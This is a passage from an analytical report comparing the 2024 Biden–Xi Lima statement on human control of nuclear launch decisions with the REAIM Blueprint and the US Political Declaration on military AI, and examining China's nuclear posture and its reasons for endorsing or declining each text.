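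Under Measures E and G, personnel should take appropriate care, and those who use or approve the use of AI should have enough training to understand its limits and avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. Neither of the other texts mentions automation bias.

Measures D, F, H and I concern the systems. States should reduce unintended bias, keep records that their own personnel can audit, give each system a well-defined use, and test it throughout its life. Steene and Jenks stress that the auditing is internal, so no foreign government can inspect the records. They also read "appropriate and rigorous" testing to mean that the worse a failure would be, the more rigorously a state should test.

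Measure J deals with safeguards, such as the ability to notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Steene and Jenks give the example of an autonomous safeguard, an AI that monitors a space rocket's flight and destroys the rocket if something goes wrong, because it can react faster than a person. A state could follow the Declaration faithfully and still take people out of a process where a machine is safer, which is nearly the opposite of what the two leaders affirmed in Lima.

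The Declaration changes from "should" to "will" for the commitments that follow, which are to carry out the measures, report on them and keep meeting. This is the firmest language in any of the three texts, but it leaves states a good deal of discretion. Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each state decides what is appropriate. The Declaration doesn't provide for inspections or deadlines.

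China may differ most on the commitment to publish information. The State Department (2023) told the trade publication Breaking Defense in written answers that the United States had already published policies on how it was carrying out the practices, and contrasted this with "the opaque policies of Russia and China". A state that endorsed the text and then published little would invite the same comparison.

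### The rest of the Blueprint

South Korean officials said that the Blueprint covers much of the same ground as the American Declaration, according to a Reuters report on ThePrint. This is fair as a description of the topics, since both texts include legal review, testing, training, national oversight and monitoring. The Blueprint also covers topics that the Declaration does not, including the spread of weapons of mass destruction, help for developing countries, and the collection, storage and deletion of data.

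The verbs are very different, though. Only three of the Blueprint's twenty numbered paragraphs begin with "commit", and they commit states to further discussion, cooperation on building capacity, and continued dialogue. The first of these lists testing, oversight and training as measures that states will discuss developing. Endorsers "encourage" legal reviews, "note" the importance of data, and acknowledge that data needs more discussion. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, picked out legal review and data governance, along with the nuclear clause, as points that could help norms to develop. They may, but endorsing the Blueprint does not commit a state to review or regulate anything in particular.

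The Blueprint goes further than the final Declaration on people's role in the use of force. One of its principles for responsible military AI is that humans remain accountable and can never transfer that accountability to machines. Another is that "appropriate human involvement needs to be maintained", including measures that "relate to" human judgement and control over the use of force. The phrasing is cautious, but it covers a subject that the Americans had removed from their own text. Endorsing the Blueprint therefore means accepting more about human control, but less about testing and management, than endorsing the Declaration does.

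One paragraph of the Blueprint acknowledges the American Political Declaration by name, in a list of initiatives that also includes several UN bodies. This is much less than an endorsement, but a state that supported the Blueprint would have put its name to a text that recognizes the Declaration as one of the existing initiatives in the field.

The only comparable sentence in the Lima readouts is about developing military AI prudently and responsibly. It mentions development but not deployment or use, and it sets no standard by which another government could judge whether a programme is prudent.

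### A missile warning, step by step

To see how the texts differ, suppose that an infrared sensor on a satellite detects a burst of heat over a rival's territory. Software compares the burst with stored examples and classifies it as a ballistic missile launch. A second program combines this result with data on the country's own forces and ranks the possible responses, from waiting to retaliating at once. The leader reads the ranking and decides. An automated network then transmits the order to the missile crews.

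The table marks which steps each text covers. On a strict reading, a text covers only what it names, while on a loose reading it also covers whatever those things depend on. The marks are judgements about wording, and a government's lawyers might mark some steps differently. "Blueprint" here refers only to the nuclear clause of that document, and "Declaration" refers to the final version.

| Step | Lima, strict | Lima, loose | Blueprint, strict | Blueprint, loose | Declaration, strict | Declaration, loose |
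|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reports heat | No | Yes | Arguable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Software classifies it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second system ranks responses | No | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leader decides | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes | No | Training only |
| Network transmits the order | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it uses AI | Yes |

On the strict reading, the Lima sentence covers only the leader's decision, so a government could automate the other four steps and still say it had kept to what it affirmed. On the loose reading, a leader who acts on a false classification, or whose order the network garbles, does not really control the decision, so the sentence covers all five steps and hardly differs from the Blueprint's clause. How far China's choice in Lima differed from its choice in Seoul therefore depends partly on how Beijing reads the Lima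 sentence, which neither account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explains.

The strict reading is probably the safer guide to what a government would admit it had accepted. Su and colleagues warn that even an agreed principle on AI in nuclear command and control might not apply to early-warning systems, surveillance or missiles. A state could say that the satellite and its software belong to its warning system, and that the Lima statement therefore does not cover them.

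That argument would be harder to make under the Blueprint. Deciding whether a heat signal is a missile is critical to informing the leader by almost any definition, and transmitting the order is clearly part of executing it. Other steps are easier to dispute. A government might call the ranking of responses useful but not critical, since the leader could choose without it. It might also deny that a sensor's automatic measurement is an "action" in which a person could be involved.

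The Declaration would have the state test the two programs, keep records of how they were built, train the people who use them and have a way to deal with failures, but it doesn't require human control at any of the five steps. Steene and Jenks include both decision support and the combining of intelligence data in its scope, and on their sliding scale, software that warns of nuclear attack should get the strictest testing. A government could object that Washington set nuclear systems aside when it removed the nuclear clause. Nothing in the final text exempts them, but Jenkins's remark about needing more discussion would give the objection some support.

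The leader could also give a standing order in advance for the network to launch without further approval if the sensors show an attack of a certain size and the capital stops responding. A person made that decision, perhaps years earlier and after much thought, so a government could claim that the order satisfies the Lima sentence on the strict reading. It fails the Blueprint's clause, because no person has control when the system executes the decision. Such arrangements have some basis in reality. Depp expected Russia in particular to resist a nuclear pledge, because he says it "champions nuclear systems that blur the line of human control".

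### How much control is enough?

The Lima statement is the narrowest of the three texts, but it does not make clear what it requires, even at the one step it certainly covers.

Two leaders could receive the same warning in very different circumstances. The first has four minutes and a screen that shows a confirmed launch and three ranked options. She cannot see the sensor data, and her officers cannot independently check the classification. The second has half an hour, separate readings from ground radar, and advisers who can question the software's conclusion. She can also wait, because her forces would survive a first strike. Both leaders make the decision themselves, so on a strict reading both governments have done what Biden and Xi said was needed, but most people would say that only the second leader is in control.

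The Blueprint's clause would help the first leader a little, since it would also put people in control of the classification. But it does not specify what those people would need to know or be able to do. An officer who has ten seconds to press "confirm" is involved in the process and might count as controlling it. Su and colleagues note that the Blueprint leaves the meaning of "human control and involvement" open, and that a common definition is harder to reach because nuclear-armed states have different procedures for authorising a launch and disclose different amounts about them. An officer may also have the formal power to reject a warning but expect punishment for using it, and neither nuclear text addresses that.

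An operator with enough time and a formal veto could still judge badly. Su and colleagues describe two opposite errors, relying too heavily on an AI system's output and distrusting it too much. They warn that if the output concerns an incoming attack, either error could have consequences as serious as a nuclear response. The Declaration's measure on automation bias addresses the first error directly. The Blueprint touches on both in one of its general principles, which says personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what a system produces. The Lima statement doesn't address either error.

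Other governments would also struggle to check whether a state was following even a precise rule. Software need not change how a weapon looks, so outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether a system uses AI at all, let alone how much the AI influenced a decision. Su and colleagues think the access needed to check this in nuclear forces is practically impossible to get, even between cooperating states.

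The most striking omission is time, because France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already addressed it in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), the joint paper behind the nuclear formula. They submitted it to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Su and colleagues, a separate point in the paper calls for procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis, though it does not specify how many minutes are sufficient. The first Political Declaration and then the Blueprint included the formula on human control, and the Lima statement kept its central idea, but none of them includes the point about time.

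## What would each commitment have cost China's forces?

China gave up very little in Lima when it affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Its nuclear forces have traditionally had no need for quick decisions, and the Communist Party has its own reasons for never letting anyone else, human or machine, order a launch. The Blueprint and the Political Declaration cover conventional programmes that matter much more to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). On this view, China chose its commitments by how much they would restrict its forces.

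Much of this is persuasive, but China's nuclear posture is changing in ways that make speed more valuable, and it is not clear that the wider declarations would have constrained its forces much.

### A force that could wait

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), a paper for a research centre at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, concludes that China still appears to follow this policy. China’s missile exercises assume that an enemy has already struck with nuclear weapons, and the Chinese writers who want to drop the policy remain a minority.

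For most of that time, China also stored its warheads apart from its missiles. Crews would have had to bring the two together before retaliating, which Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security estimates would have taken hours or possibly days. The main attraction of an automated launch is speed, and a country that plans to retaliate hours after an attack gains nothing by deciding in seconds.

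Some American officials doubt China's no-first-use pledge. In 2021 the head of US Strategic Command said he could drive a truck through it. Cheng also describes a 2004 Chinese military text that lists circumstances in which China might lower its threshold for nuclear threats, such as conventional attacks on nuclear plants or major cities. This dispute has limited bearing on how much the Lima sentence restricts China's forces, because a Chinese leader who broke the no-first-use pledge would still be a person making the decision.

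Political leaders' tight control of China's nuclear weapons is a second reason to think the pledge placed little constraint on its forces. In 1967 the Central Military Commission, China's top military decision-making body, took direct control of the missile force's development, deployments and operations, according to Cunningham (2020). When Chinese leaders later had to choose between strict control and making the force more likely to survive an attack, they chose control. Today an order for a nuclear strike would probably go straight from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns, according to a study cited in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026).

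Xi chairs the commission. The PLA belongs to the Party rather than the state, and the Party's hold on power depends on nobody else being able to use force on their own authority. A machine that could launch missiles by itself would violate that condition, as would a disobedient general. Cheng expects Xi to be reluctant even to authorise officers in advance to launch in certain circumstances (pre-delegation), because he has centralised power and doubts the PLA's reliability.

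Those doubts could also make automation more attractive, since a machine can't plot against Xi. His anti-corruption campaign has removed two commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025*. But the same report blames corruption for faulty equipment, including malfunctioning lids on missile silos, so he has little reason to trust the hardware more than the generals. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge an automated retaliation system unlikely. An expert they mention warned against one in the PLA's own newspaper in 2021, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983.

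### Less time to decide

China is moving away from a nuclear force that could wait before retaliating. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has an estimated 620 today, and it has built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles since 2020. The U.S. Department of Defense put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024. It thought production had slowed but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

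Independent estimates are close to the official one. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 600 warheads, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) gives about 620 for January 2026. Largely the same people produced both figures, so the agreement between them is weak confirmation. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026), however, argues that the Pentagon has a bad record of judging how fast China's arsenal is growing.

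For human control, the number of warheads matters less than how quickly China could launch them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that perhaps 34 warheads were with operational forces in January 2026 and the rest were in storage. The Pentagon believes the PLA has loaded more than 100 of the new silos with missiles. Both estimates can be true, because a missile can sit in a silo without a warhead.

Zhang attributes the buildup mainly to fear for the force's survival. Chinese leaders worry that American weapons could destroy many of their missiles on the ground and that missile defences could stop the rest. One remedy is to launch before the enemy's warheads land, which Americans call launch on warning and the Chinese call by a term that translates as "early warning counterstrike".

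Under a launch-on-warning posture, an infrared satellite would detect an enemy missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre would receive the alert within three to four minutes, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Large ground radars would then pick up the missile and corroborate the warning. Officers would have to reach and brief the leader, receive an order and pass it to the silos before the first warhead arrived. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to China, and one fired from a nearby submarine could take much less. The nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen, whom Cheng quotes, thinks such a posture would leave only "a couple of minutes of deliberation".

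China may not have adopted a launch-on-warning posture yet. *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) finds that China has all three elements of a rudimentary version (warning sensors, missiles ready to fire and a command system fast enough to connect them) but does not appear to have adopted it. China's November 2025 arms control white paper mentions early warning and rapid response, but the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* concludes that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. The PLA has, however, practised something close to launch on warning. In December 2024, a few weeks after Lima, it launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre.

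Software that saves thirty seconds is worth having when a leader has only minutes to decide. Richter and Tom find that Chinese military researchers want to use machine learning to combine data from many sensors into a single assessment of whether a missile is coming. American practice requires confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radar. A combined assessment can be faster and less vulnerable to an error in one sensor, but officers may no longer be able to tell whether the satellite and the radar each detected the missile. Richter and Tom also report that a research director in the Rocket Force won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. Their evidence is mostly technical papers, which show what engineers are studying rather than what the PLA has put into service.

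On a strict reading of the sentence, Xi gave up no more in Lima than it seemed. Launch on warning is compatible with it, however much the warning depends on software, because Xi would still give the order. On a loose reading, the sentence would restrict the software that a faster posture makes more useful, and China would be giving up more each year.

The Blueprint's nuclear clause is harder to read narrowly, since it covers actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision. A Chinese planner who wanted automated warning could therefore readily accept the Lima sentence and still object to the Blueprint's clause. There is no evidence that anyone in Beijing reasoned this way, but it would explain both 2024 decisions without assuming that China changed its mind between them.

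The faster posture also puts China's no-first-use policy at risk. Chinese leaders could say that launching on warning is retaliation, because the enemy has already fired. If the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were keeping their promise.

### What the PLA wants from AI

Chinese military writers expect the next form of war to be "intelligentized" (智能化). In their account, armies first mechanised with tanks, ships and aircraft, then linked these through sensors and networks. In the next stage, they expect AI to interpret sensor data, advise commanders, choose among targets and run unmanned weapons. This is also official policy. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and in his report to the 2022 Party congress Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

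The U.S. Department of Defense counts more than 500 Chinese satellites that can gather intelligence, and reports that the PLA is investing in automated detection and tracking from low orbit. The main military purpose is to find American ships and aircraft far from China's coast and guide missiles to them. Saalman lists AI functions in Chinese radars, bombers and missiles, and in the GJ-11 uncrewed combat aircraft and the JARI uncrewed boat. Because the Chinese government publishes little, the list draws heavily on technical journals and on media and industry reports, and it may include features that manufacturers advertise but have not made to work.

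Suppose a satellite photographs part of the western Pacific. Software identifies one of the ships as an aircraft carrier and recommends a missile battery, and an officer approves the strike. Most of the Political Declaration's measures would not weaken this system. Even without the declaration, the PLA would want to test the software and train the officer not to approve every recommendation, because a missile that hits a tanker instead of a carrier is wasted. China's delegation in Seoul also recommended training and risk assessment.

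Other measures could hinder China's forces. Review by senior officials would slow the introduction of new systems. A "well-defined use" for each system would be awkward for software that engineers keep adapting to new tasks. The Declaration mentions the ability to switch off a weapon that acts in unintended ways as one possible safeguard, but for a drone far out at sea this requires a radio link that an enemy could jam or hijack.

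The Blueprint's principle of appropriate human involvement in the use of force poses the same difficulty. An operator can easily approve each target for one drone, but doing so for a swarm of two hundred requires two hundred good connections and a great deal of time, and the PLA could count on neither in a war with the United States. Swarms are attractive largely because they can keep operating when the connection fails. China could argue that approving the whole attack in advance is "appropriate" involvement, but other governments might not accept that.

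The nuclear part of this force is also hard to separate from the rest. The DF-26, a missile suited to attacking ships and bases at long range, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Saalman points out that the United States accepts "human control" for nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" for conventional weapons, and that weapons with both roles complicate the distinction. A promise about the software that directs a DF-26 could therefore affect conventional war planning. The Lima sentence avoids this problem if it covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon.

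This reluctance is not unique to China. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments like to keep their options open in the early stages of adopting a technology. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) lists intelligence analysis, decision support, targeting recommendations and autonomous manoeuvre among the military advantages of AI, and treats both countries as competing for them. However, Washington endorsed the wider declarations and kept building such systems, which is a reason to doubt how much the declarations restrain anyone.

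### What checking would reveal

A government may also avoid a commitment because other states would want to verify its compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control in general, because monitoring has to show enough to prove that a state is complying without showing so much that it endangers the state's security. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where the access that inspectors needed to rule out hidden weapons could also have helped an enemy plan an attack.

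The argument is that an agreement that depends on monitoring is possible only if a state can show the other side enough to make it confident that nobody is cheating, without showing so much that the state becomes easier to attack.

Missile silos come fairly close to meeting this condition. Satellites can count them, and the count reveals little about how the missiles work, though it does reveal where the silos are, which the builders already had to accept. Software is much further from meeting it. To confirm that an officer can reject the computer's classification of a target, inspectors would need to see the screen, the time available, the record of past rejections and the program's error rates. An enemy with the same information would know which decoys the program misclassifies and how long the officer takes to notice. For software, therefore, *a* is high and *b* is low.

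Inspectors can also return a year later and expect to recognise the silos they counted, but an engineer can change a program an hour after they leave. A single software inspection therefore proves little, and continuous access would reveal still more. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar with Vaynman, notes that information used for monitoring can expose other capabilities or targets. Monitoring software is likely to have this effect, because the program that recognises ships may share its code, data and satellites with the one that recognises missile launches. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines the further complication that most technology also has civilian uses that states do not want to limit. Image recognition is one example.

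China may feel the danger more than the United States does. For decades its small nuclear force survived partly because enemies did not know where the missiles were. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing arguing that American AI could help find mobile launchers and so make nuclear retaliation less credible. A government that fears this has good reason to keep quiet about how it hides, moves and directs its forces.

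The theory explains why the two countries could agree in Lima. Neither asked to inspect anything, so *a* was zero. But the Blueprint and the Declaration do not provide for inspections either, so under a strict reading of the theory, China had no reason to avoid them.

### Were the wider texts really expensive?

A state can endorse the Blueprint and change nothing, and even the firmer Declaration leaves each state wide discretion. The United States endorsed both without abandoning any major military AI programme. China could have joined, as dozens of other states did, and continued almost all its existing military AI work.

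Those who think China stayed out because of the burden on its forces can reply that even a soft text invites scrutiny. The Declaration's promise to publish information was almost no burden for Washington, but China would have had to disclose information it normally withholds or explain why it was disclosing so little.

Modest commitments can also lead to more demanding ones. The REAIM summits moved from the call to action that China supported in 2023 to the more ambitious Blueprint in about 19 months. A government that had endorsed the second text would have found it harder to refuse a third. Endorsers of the Declaration also agree to keep meeting, and at every meeting they can be asked what they have each done.

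But the Lima sentence also exposed China to later demands. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* urged Trump and Xi in 2026 to start talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* warned that states agree on human control of nuclear decisions without agreeing on what it means, and called for more clarity. Beijing can ignore think tanks, and under the Lima statement it answers to only one other government, so it faces fewer demands than under a wider declaration, though still some.

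The reply works better for the Declaration than for the Blueprint, which has no similar promise to publish. Secrecy is also an incomplete explanation, because a government can evidently keep important nuclear secrets and still support such a text. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop disclosing how many nuclear weapons it has, as Kristensen and Korda note, and three years later it co-hosted the summit that produced the Blueprint.

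China's record on nuclear risk reduction also only partly supports the cost explanation. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, affirming human control is the only exception to China's unwillingness to advance discussions of nuclear risk reduction, either with the United States or among the five permanent members of the Security Council. This fits the cost explanation, since the affirmation was about the least demanding step available. Yet China has also resisted American requests for regular notice of missile tests, which would reveal little beyond what satellites can see. It has such an arrangement with Russia, so the information itself can't be too sensitive to share. China may trust Moscow more, or it may not want to give Washington a standing right to be told, and neither reason has much to do with the direct cost to its forces.

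The burden on China's forces therefore explains China's acceptance of the Lima sentence better than its absence from the other two texts. A commitment that imposes almost no burden is easy to accept, but the Blueprint's burden was probably small enough for other considerations to outweigh it.

### The promise of 1998

China had made a similar nuclear promise to the United States before. At a summit in Beijing on 27 June 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other.

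A crew "detargets" a missile by replacing the target coordinates in its guidance computer with a point in the ocean, or by erasing them. On a modern missile, the crew can restore the original coordinates within minutes, and outsiders cannot tell whether they have done so. The promise to detarget meant even less for China at the time because it kept its warheads separate from its missiles. Attaching a warhead took hours, so entering a target would have added little to the delay.

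The 1998 promise therefore required little of China's forces, could be reversed quickly and was impossible to verify. The Lima sentence also requires little of them and cannot be verified. A government could withdraw the statement quickly, but reversing it in practice would take longer because an automated launch system takes years to build.

The earlier promise did not stop either country from modernising its nuclear forces or planning for war with the other, and it placed no limit on the buildup that China began two decades later. It did last, however. In 2000 the five permanent members of the Security Council jointly declared that none of their nuclear weapons was targeted at any state, and they repeated this in January 2022. China made this promise both to Washington alone and as one of five, which is some evidence that it mattered to China how little the promise restricted its forces.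 The five are, though, a much smaller and more select group than the governments that met in Seoul.

### Can a free promise be worth anything?

Critics of the Lima statement can argue that the two presidents promised not to do something that neither wanted to do. On this view, a promise is informative only if a government with bad intentions would have refused to make it. China could have affirmed human control while secretly building an automated launch system, and nobody would have known. The statement does not define human control, and it concerns a scenario that Perry World House calls "relatively easy to disavow".

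This is slightly overstated, because renouncing automation does give something up. An article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence, argues that an automated system could make a nuclear threat more believable. An enemy may doubt that a leader would order a retaliation that could not save the country, but an automated system would retaliate without that order. Such a system deters only if the enemy knows about it. A government that has publicly affirmed human control can still build one in secret, but it will struggle to use it as an open threat. The Lima sentence therefore does rule out the kind of automation with the clearest strategic use. China gave up that option, though it has shown no sign of wanting it.

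Lonergan suggests judging talks and channels between the two countries on AI as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, rather than as arms control. The Lima sentence does better by this standard, but not very well. The Americans learned nothing from it about how China's warning system works or how much AI it contains. It gave officials an agreed principle to start from, which is useful only if they go on to discuss how each side applies it.

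The pledge may matter most inside China. Xi's words carry great weight in the PLA. Cheng cites a comparison of two editions of a leading Chinese military text, in which the later edition relied more heavily on quotations from him. An engineer who proposed automated retaliation would now have to explain why the proposal did not contradict a public statement by Xi, who chairs the Central Military Commission. This effect is plausible, but nobody outside the PLA can observe it. However, Saalman notes that the white paper of November 2025 returned to general language about human control of "relevant weapons systems" and did not single out nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons are presumably relevant, so China has not withdrawn the principle, but a government that wanted to establish it firmly at home would probably have repeated it there.

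The statement placed almost no restraint on China's forces in 2024, but it could become more useful as leaders have less time to decide whether to launch. If China adopts launch on warning, American officials can cite Xi's words when they ask how many minutes he would have to decide and whether anyone could overrule the software.

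## Does it matter who wrote the text?

The wider declarations would probably have restricted China's forces little, so China may have objected more to who wrote them than to what they said. A country that endorses a rival's text accepts the rival's right to set the rules. The drafter also chooses which problems the text covers, and can leave out whatever would trouble its own forces. China complains about both in its policy documents, but does not name the Political Declaration there.

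### How Washington made the Declaration

The Declaration began as American defence policy. The Pentagon published an AI strategy in 2018 and five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and NATO later adopted very similar principles. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial* (2023) describes the February 2023 draft as "internationalizing" these Pentagon and NATO texts. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) quotes Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's head of policy, saying that the Declaration built on more than a decade of the department's work.

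No other government publicly supported the draft when the United States released it. In April, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called it a "unilateral statement" and advised the US government to work with its closest allies to make it multilateral. American officials then spent months negotiating with possible supporters, and Depp attributes most of the changes to haggling over individual words.

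One small change suggests whose wording counted. Between the February draft and the November text, the steps that states should take against unintended bias went from "deliberate" to "proactive". Depp thinks the new word stresses fixing bias before it shows. The commentary by Steene and Jenks suggests a simpler origin, since "deliberate steps" is the Pentagon's phrase and "proactive steps" is NATO's. Replacing the Pentagon's wording with that of a US-led alliance would not have reassured Beijing.

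The removal of the nuclear clause shows that outsiders could also win a major concession by withholding their support. China could have bargained in the same way, and its endorsement would have been worth more than almost any other. But there is no public evidence that American officials showed Beijing a revised draft, or that Beijing asked for changes. From what is publicly known, China had no influence on the final wording and may not have sought any.

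From November 2023, a state had to endorse the text before it could help "refine these measures or establish additional measures". China would have had to accept the existing ten measures first, and would then have been one of about fifty states with a say in any changes.

Governments could also attend meetings without endorsing the Declaration. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push for* (2024) reports that 14 did so as observers at the first plenary, though it doesn't name them. The agenda drew heavily on Pentagon practice, and the designer of the Pentagon's online toolkit for responsible AI walked the delegates through it. The meeting set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain took testing and safeguards, the most technical subjects, because the Americans thought they had most to offer there. Canada and Portugal took training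 and documentation, and Austria took legal review and senior oversight.

Austria is neutral and has campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so Washington did share some control with a government that disagreed with it. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that the Americans did not have "a monopoly on good ideas". She was probably sincere, but observers who may comment on how to carry out a text have much less influence than Xi had in Lima, where there could be no text without his consent.

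China also had reason to wonder how the United States would use the Declaration. Perry World House (2026) quotes the American hope that it would define irresponsible state behaviour in "far more granular detail". China could expect the United States to apply that definition to China.

### What China had already proposed

China published its own proposals on military AI 14 months before the Americans released their draft. On 13 December 2021 Li Song, its ambassador for disarmament, submitted a position paper in Geneva to a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. According to Xinhua (2021), Li called it China's first proposal to regulate military AI and the first of its kind under that treaty. If the Chinese government believed it was first, it had an extra reason not to sign a later American version.

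Much of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) would fit in the American text. It calls for weapons that comply with the laws of war, trained operators, accountability and regulation that varies with the risk. It is stricter than the final Declaration on one point, calling for people to be able to suspend a weapon "at any time". But it also asks states not to seek "absolute military advantage", to avoid drawing "ideological lines" and to remove "man-made barriers" to technology. The Declaration contains nothing like these requests.

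China was more specific the next year, and much narrower. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), it divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and gives five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

- The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No person intervenes in or controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
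- It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China suggests that states could negotiate a binding ban on weapons with all five characteristics. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, since it might kill the army's own soldiers and could not be switched off.

Suppose instead that an armed drone searches for radar stations, chooses one and destroys it, and that its operator can't recall it after launch. Because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn on the way, it lacks two of the five characteristics and falls outside the proposed ban. It also doesn't meet China's definition of an acceptable weapon, which people must be able to suspend at any time. The paper does not settle what states should do about weapons that fit neither definition. Even for acceptable weapons, each state would decide on its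 own measures.

The paper also largely leaves out machines that don't kill, such as reconnaissance drones, however autonomous they are. The Declaration covers these and much software as well. China was therefore willing to consider a treaty, which Washington opposed, but only for a category that included almost no systems. This supports the cost explanation, because China chose a narrow and undemanding commitment even when it wrote the text itself.

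In October 2023, Xi announced a broader set of principles, mostly about civilian AI, called the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). Its one sentence on military AI asks all countries, "especially major countries", to adopt a prudent and responsible attitude. The initiative also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and the disruption of supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures". These objections must be aimed mainly at the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Washington announced further restrictions the day before the ministry publicised the initiative, as International Business Times reported, though the ministry had presumably written the text before then. Within days, China (2023) sent the initiative to the UN Secretary-General for circulation.

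The fullest recent statement is the State Council Information Office's white paper of November 2025, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. In it, the Chinese government restates its position on human control and makes its clearest objection to other countries' rules. It says that "discriminatory and exclusive" rules and codes of conduct formulated by "certain country blocs" "cannot replace universally accepted international norms", let alone excuse sanctions. The passage covers space and cyberspace as well as AI, and its description would fit many other texts besides the Declaration.

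The table compares these Chinese documents with the final Declaration.

| Subject | China's documents, 2021–2025 | Political Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Weapons must comply | Use must comply, and states should take steps such as legal reviews |
| Human control | Required for "relevant weapon systems" | Mentioned in the introduction, but no measure requires it |
| Stopping a system | People should be able to suspend it at any time | One example of a safeguard |
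| Training | Necessary for operators | Necessary, and should reduce automation bias |
| Higher risks | "Tiered and categorized" regulation | Senior oversight and more rigorous testing |
| Openness | Exchanges of experience | A promise to publish "appropriate information" |
| Military advantage | States should not seek an absolute one | No mention |
| Exclusive groups | Opposed | No mention |
| Barriers to technology | States should remove them | No mention |

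The two governments agree on most of what an army should do with its own AI. They differ more about relations between states, and each has put demands in its text that would mainly constrain the other. A rule against seeking absolute military advantage restrains whoever is ahead, which China believes is the United States. A promise to publish information is harder for the more secretive government. Washington is unlikely to endorse China's principles as they stand, because doing so would weaken its own case for restricting chip exports.

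This makes authorship hard to separate from content. China may dislike the American text because Washington wrote it, or because Washington left out the three things in the last rows of the table. There is a small clue in the Lima readouts. China had already used their phrase about military AI, "prudent and responsible manner", in 2021 and 2022. If Chinese diplomats supplied it, the two leaders paired a Western nuclear principle with a Chinese formula on military AI. But the phrase is fairly ordinary, and China left it out of its first account of the meeting, which is odd if China contributed it.

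### Chinese criticism of American rule-making

Chinese officials usually criticise American rule-making without naming the United States. In February 2026 Li Chijiang, a deputy director-general for arms control at the foreign ministry, urged all countries to abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and support the UN's role, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Wu Qian, a defence ministry spokesperson, has opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* reports. Neither official said China stayed out of the Declaration because the United States wrote it.

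Scholars and journalists are blunter. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University, Xiao (2025) criticises Washington for building "exclusive technology alliances with like-minded partners" but calls the understanding between Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons "a valuable precedent". Xiao therefore objects to China being shut out, but not to agreements with the Americans as such.

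Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper *Beijing Daily*, explains why neither China nor the United States had joined the latest REAIM text. Jin accuses Washington of preferring "small-circle" rules among its allies to standards it would have to shape with China. The reasons Jin gives for China's decision include vague principles and the danger of entrenching Western dominance. Jin also writes that China is catching up in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy it. This argument about the military disadvantages of joining is unusually frank for a Chinese newspaper. Jin doesn't speak for the government, but state media would be unlikely to print an explanation that offended officials.

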